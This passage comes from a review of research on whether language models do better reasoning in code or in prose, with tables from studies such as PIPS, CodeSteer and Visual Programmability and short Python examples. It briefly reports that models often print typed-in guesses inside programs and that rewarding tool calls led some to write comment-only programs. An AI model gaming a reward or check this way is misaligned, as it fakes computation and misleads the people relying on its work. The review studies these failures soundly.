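The only Python system in Chen, Zhong and colleagues' comparison is V-Thinker, which scored 20.5, while the SVGLM models scored 23.1 to 30.9. The gap could easily come from the training data, because V-Thinker is a separate model with its own training, while SVGLM trained on geometry problems from MathCanvas-Instruct, a collection by the makers of the test. They also discuss CodePlot-CoT, a 2025 system that learns to write plotting code as part of a geometry solution, but didn't include it in the comparison.

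SVGLM was also trained to draw boxes around objects in photographs. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in an image, it scored 1.9 to 8.2 points higher than models trained on prose. A box takes only four numbers in either SVG or Python, so this result doesn't favour SVG. A direct test of the argument would be to translate the 8,000 geometry drawings into Python and train the same three models on them.

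## Choosing between a program and prose

Most of the experiments so far fixed the form of the answer in advance, but the better form varies. GPT-5.6-luna did much better on CwI-Bench overall with Python, but worse on three tasks. Several groups have therefore built systems that decide for each question whether to write code.

### Why a fixed rule fails

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, gave six models up to 14 tasks, all of which a program can in principle solve. They compared ten methods. One required prose, another required a program, which Python then ran, and a third used OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which leaves the choice to the model. These are some of the success rates for GPT-4o:

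| Task | Prose only | Code only | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Counting letters in a word | 71% | 100% | 89% |
| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| Lifting boxes with robots | 57% | 30% | 50% |
| Working out dates | 88% | 64% | 76% |
| Logical deduction | 91% | 79% | 82% |
| GSM-Hard | 80% | 82% | 79% |

On six of these seven tasks, free choice scored between the two fixed rules. Across all 14 tasks, prose and code scored almost the same, at 79.9 and 80.3, when each score is divided by the best one for its task.

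Code can lose even on a question that suits it. In one date problem, Jane quit her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed, and the model must give the date one year before today. A correct program is short:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta
today = date(2020, 3, 20) + timedelta(days=176)
print(today.replace(year=today.year - 1))
```

It prints 2019-09-12. GPT-4o answered this question correctly in prose, but its program left out the 176 days. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues think the code format restricts the model's reasoning on such questions. When the model reasoned before writing the program, its score on dates rose from 64% to 72%, still well below its score in prose.

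The box-lifting task is hard to program because the code must divide boxes of different weights among robots that can team up. One of the programs GPT-4o wrote for it never stopped running. Some questions, such as whether a remark is sarcastic, have no useful algorithm.

### Programs that only print a guess

A model can also comply with a request for code without computing anything. In the Game of 24, the task is to combine four numbers, each used once, into an expression equal to 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, a model might write this:

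```python
# 4 * 8 is 32, and 32 - 8 is 24.
print("4 * 8 - 8")
```

The reasoning is all in the comment, and the answer is wrong because it leaves out the 7. A more useful program searches for the answer:

```python
from itertools import permutations, product
for a, b, c, d in permutations([4, 7, 8, 8]):
    for x, y, z in product("+-*", repeat=3):
        guess = f"({a}{x}({b}{y}{c})){z}{d}"
        if eval(guess) == 24:
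            print(guess)
```

The first line it prints is `(4+(7-8))*8`. A full version would also try division and other positions for the brackets.

GPT-4o solved 5% of these puzzles when the prompt simply told it to use code, and 88% with a longer prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. It wrote code every time under both prompts, so the kind of program it wrote mattered far more than whether it wrote one.

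In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found that on tasks that suit an algorithm, more than half of the programs Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote using Program of Thoughts contained a typed-in answer. One program was supposed to count the large objects in a picture that were both in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. It set two counts to 0, described the picture in comments, changed the counts to 2 and 1, and returned 3, but the correct answer was 1.

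When a model is asked to answer by writing programs, its score can mostly reflect reasoning it did in prose. On CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships, o4-mini scored 80.0% with Program of Thoughts, but only 1.2% of its programs did any real computation.

Training can make the problem worse. *CodeDance* (2025) reports that rewarding every successful tool call led a model to write programs that contained only comments, as Thyme did under a similar reward.

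### When models choose code

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in prose and large ones in code, and got both right. It made its mistakes on medium-sized numbers, which were too large to multiply in prose, though it still did so. The next table splits its answers by whether it used prose or code.

| Task | Answered in code | Right when in code | Right when in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
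| Multiplying numbers | 77% | 100% | 30% |
| Counting letters | 90% | 93% | 50% |
| GSM-Hard | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| Counting and probability | 55% | 89% | 89% |
| Working out dates | 57% | 67% | 88% |

The rates for code and prose come from different questions, and the model may have used one form for the harder ones. For multiplication, though, the prose answers were mostly wrong even though they covered the smaller numbers. GPT-4o should have started using code at smaller numbers, and it probably should have used code less often for date questions.

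Smaller models sometimes chose better between code and prose. GPT-4o never used code for the Game of 24 and solved 18% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 always used it and solved 62% and 92%. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues suggest that the larger model was overconfident in its prose reasoning. But code isn't always the better choice, since GPT-3.5 scored 25% on date problems with Code Interpreter and 53% in prose.

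They also had each model rate its confidence in code and in prose from 0 to 10 and use the form with the higher rating. This worked well for GPT-4o, but averaged over the six models it scored 69.4, below both prose only (73.9) and code only (77.2). The best method, at 79.5, was to have the model answer both ways and reconcile the two answers. It used about five times as many tokens as code only.

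*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) describes a model trained to call Python only when it predicts a benefit. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a small separate model to choose between code and prose for GPT-4o. On 37 tasks, scored in the same relative way, choosing once per question gave 77.9, compared with 69.6 for code and 52.1 for prose. On the nine tasks absent from the small model's training, choosing scored 72.1 and code 63.2.

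The full CodeSteer system scored 86.4 by reviewing each answer and switching between code and prose over several rounds, so extra attempts may explain part of its lead. It also scans each program for loops, searches and other signs of real computation, and without this scan the score fell to 77.3.

### Per-instance program synthesis, step by step

Stein and colleagues named their system PIPS, for per-instance program synthesis. It first decides whether to write a program. The model reads the question and, before trying to solve it, estimates ten probabilities, such as the chance that its first program would run or that code would handle special cases better than prose. A logistic classifier combines the ten estimates p₁ to p₁₀:

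P(code) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁p₁ + … + w₁₀p₁₀)))

The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on a fifth of the questions and tested the system on the rest. If the classifier selects prose, the model answers with an ordinary chain of thought.

If the model favours code, it next turns the question into structured data. For the picture with the cyan object, it lists every object in JSON with its colour, material, size and position. It then writes a function that takes this list as input, which makes it harder to hard-code an answer.

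The last stage checks and repairs the result. Python runs the function, and a language model reviews it against eight criteria, including whether the function uses its input, whether the answer has the right format, and whether the extracted data looks wrong. The model then receives the criticisms and revises the data, the function or both. This repeats until there are no more criticisms or the rounds run out. If the rounds run out, PIPS uses the last program.

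None of these checks uses the correct answer, so a program can pass them and still be wrong. PIPS correctly answered 1 for the picture, but apparently by luck. Its function used the `x` coordinates, which normally run from left to right, to determine what was in front and behind, and counted a yellow cube. With the `y` coordinates, it would have counted a green cube instead.

### Results on 30 tasks

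The tests were the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, and seven other tasks on mathematics, images and family relationships. Stein and colleagues report harmonic means, which give the most weight to the lowest scores. For two tasks at 10% and 90%, the ordinary mean is 50% and the harmonic mean is 18%. The last three columns give the ordinary means, calculated from the task scores.

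| Model | Chain of thought (harmonic) | Program of Thoughts (harmonic) | PIPS (harmonic) | Chain of thought (ordinary) | Program of Thoughts (ordinary) | PIPS (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.7% | 11.5% | 20.1% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.1% | 29.7% | 30.5% | 36.1% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| o4-mini | 30.4% | 34.0% | 39.7% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 53.3% |

PIPS leads for every model. With Gemini, its lead over Program of Thoughts is 8.6 points, but this shrinks to 4.9 points in the ordinary mean, and PIPS cost about four times as much per question. With GPT-4.1 mini, it leads by only about a point on either measure.

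Choosing between code and prose improved results less than extracting the data or adding the repair loop. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the system had a harmonic mean of 4.3% when it always wrote one function without extracting the data first. Adding extraction raised this to 12.9%, adding the repair loop raised it to 18.3%, and adding the choice between code and prose raised it to 20.8%. The study gives somewhat different figures elsewhere, so the order of these gains is more reliable than their exact sizes.

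The choice mattered for only about a quarter of the questions, because on the others code and prose were both right or both wrong. Where it mattered, the classifier picked the right form 65.3% of the time with Gemini. Perfect choices would have raised overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

Replacing answers typed directly into the program with computation raised accuracy by only 5.2 points on the 1,138 questions where PIPS made this repair. Repairing syntax errors raised it by 20.0 points on 200 questions. A program with a syntax error gives no answer, whereas a typed-in answer is often as good as the prose reasoning behind it.

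### Teaching a model when to turn a chart into code

*Visual Programmability* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to charts. Its model, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, starts each answer with a marker that shows whether it will use code or read the chart directly. If the marker is for code, the model writes the chart's data as a table in Python and reasons from that. In the paper's printed examples, the model works out the result itself, as in the simulated route that Tong and colleagues tested.

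Two rewards set the training apart. The decision reward depends on human labels of whether code would keep the information needed to answer each training question. The model receives the full reward for a correct answer in the labelled form, part of it for a wrong answer in that form, and nothing for using the other form.

The data reward applies only to code and compares the model's table with the true one:

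data reward = 0.2 × columns + 0.1 × rows + 0.7 × values

Here "columns" is the share of the true columns that the model's table contains, "rows" is 1 if the number of rows is right and 0 otherwise, and "values" is the share of entries that are correct, with a tolerance of 1% for numbers. A table with the right layout but half its values wrong would earn 0.65. The total reward also counts the final answer and its format:

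R = 0.8 × answer + 0.3 × decision + 0.15 × data + 0.05 × format

The four test sets range from ChartX, which has clean, regular charts, to CharXiv, which has figures from scientific papers. All three versions below were trained with reinforcement learning.

| Version | ChartX | ChartBench | ChartQA | CharXiv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never code | 61.5% | 52.8% | 86.6% | 43.8% | 61.2% |
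| Always code | 64.0% | 54.0% | 86.7% | 41.9% | 61.7% |
| Adaptive | 65.6% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Code use by the adaptive version | 76.0% | 66.6% | 98.3% | 10.1% | |

The adaptive model learned to choose differently for different charts, but the benefit was small. On CharXiv, it answered only about 7 more of the 1,323 questions correctly than direct reading did. Picking the better fixed version for each test set would give an average of 62.1%, within a point of the adaptive model's average. On ChartQA, the adaptive model used code almost every time, although code and direct reading were equally accurate.

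Both rewards affected whether the model used code. Without either reward, it never used code. With only the data reward, it always used code, and its CharXiv score fell to 39.4%. With only the decision reward, it used code for 11.0% of the ChartBench questions and averaged 61.4%.

The results also depended on model size. With 32 billion parameters, the adaptive version scored 61.0% and always-code scored 60.4%. With 3 billion, always-code scored higher, at 56.5% to 51.6%, perhaps because the small model struggled with the longer prompt that explains the choice.

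### Two charts

The first chart suits code. It shows monthly freight volumes as coloured bands stacked on one another, and the question is how much sea freight grew from January to December. A model reading the chart directly estimated 100,000 and 250,000 kg and answered 150,000. The adaptive model wrote out all 12 months for all four kinds of freight. Cut down to the two values that matter, its program was:

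```python
import pandas as pd
chart = pd.DataFrame({"month": ["January", "December"],
                      "sea": [150000, 370000]})
print(chart["sea"][1] - chart["sea"][0])
```

The difference of 220,000 kg is correct. Both models could subtract, so the gain came from reading the values more accurately. Having to fill in the whole table may have helped the model distinguish the bands.

Tang and colleagues present the second chart as one that doesn't suit code. Each of its four panels shows curves of infection over time for one value of a parameter α (0.1, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.2). The models had to find the panel where the curves for "optimal control" and "game based" adaptation are furthest apart at time 15. The adaptive model compared the panels visually and correctly answered 0.8. The always-code model wrote a table of estimates and answered 1.2.

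Tang and colleagues blame an invented table, but the table's own numbers give the right answer:

| α | Optimal control | Game based | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The model never did the subtractions. Its code redrew the chart using a column of times it had never created, and the model then judged the panels by impression. One line of Python to find the largest difference would have given 0.8. This chart is a poor fit for code because the curves have no printed values and the question needs only a rough comparison, but the error here came from the missing calculation.

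In another example from CharXiv, the model wrote a table that didn't match the figure, reasoned correctly from it, and answered 8 instead of 26.

### What predicts that a program will help

The best-supported predictor is that the answer depends on exact operations with clear rules. All five models that the steering study tested on multiplication did far better in code than in prose. For PIPS, Stein and colleagues had a language model judge whether each question has a definite algorithm, and then grouped the tasks by the majority of their questions. These are the harmonic means:

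| Model | Algorithmic tasks, prose | Algorithmic tasks, PIPS | Other tasks, prose | Other tasks, PIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.9% | 21.7% | 19.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.7% | 36.9% | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 54.8% | 26.7% | 29.2% |

The topic of a task isn't enough to decide between code and prose. In one word-sorting question, the model has to sort a list under a changed alphabet, and PIPS chose code for it with all three models. In another, the model has to find the first mistake in someone's written attempt at sorting, and PIPS chose prose.

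A clear algorithm helps only if the model can program it. On the box-lifting task, GPT-4o scored 27 points lower when required to write code than when answering in prose, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 30 points higher. On a bracket-matching task that the language model judged almost entirely algorithmic, PIPS raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 15.0% in prose to 50.6%, but lowered o4-mini's from 65.0% to 60.6% and Gemini's from 11.9% to 5.0%.

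Even when a task suits code, a model may need examples to learn which program to write. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on Countdown, a harder relative of the Game of 24 that uses the numbers 1 to 10. The model scored 36.8% in prose and 27.4% when it could also use Python. Two worked examples from its own earlier attempts raised the score with Python to 98.9%, while two prose examples gave only 38.9%.

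For images, the model must also extract the data accurately. On ChartX, the adaptive chart model answered 85.6% of questions correctly when its table scored above 0.8 on the data reward, and 48.4% when it scored below 0.6. This doesn't prove that better tables cause better answers, because a cluttered chart makes both extracting the data and answering the question harder.

Whether a chart suits code also depends on the model's size and training. An early version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate code solutions for ChartX, scored 18.4% on CharXiv. With reinforcement learning instead, the code version reached 37.0%, close to the 39.4% for prose after the same kind of training. At 32 billion parameters, the model scored 44.5% on CharXiv when it always wrote code and 35.9% when it read the charts directly, even though CharXiv's charts supposedly suited code least.

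A model's own forecast is the weakest of these predictors. The PIPS classifier weighs ten estimates. For Gemini, it relied most on whether background knowledge fits into code and whether code avoids invented steps. The most important estimates for o4-mini were whether the problem is easy to formalise and whether the first program will run. The ten estimates probably overlap a good deal, so the individual weights may not mean much. Without a fitted classifier, PIPS can rely only on the model's estimate of whether code will do better overall. This worked nearly as well as the classifier for Gemini and o4-mini, but GPT-4.1 mini's harmonic mean fell from 30.5% to 25.9%, below the 29.7% it got by using Program of Thoughts on every question.
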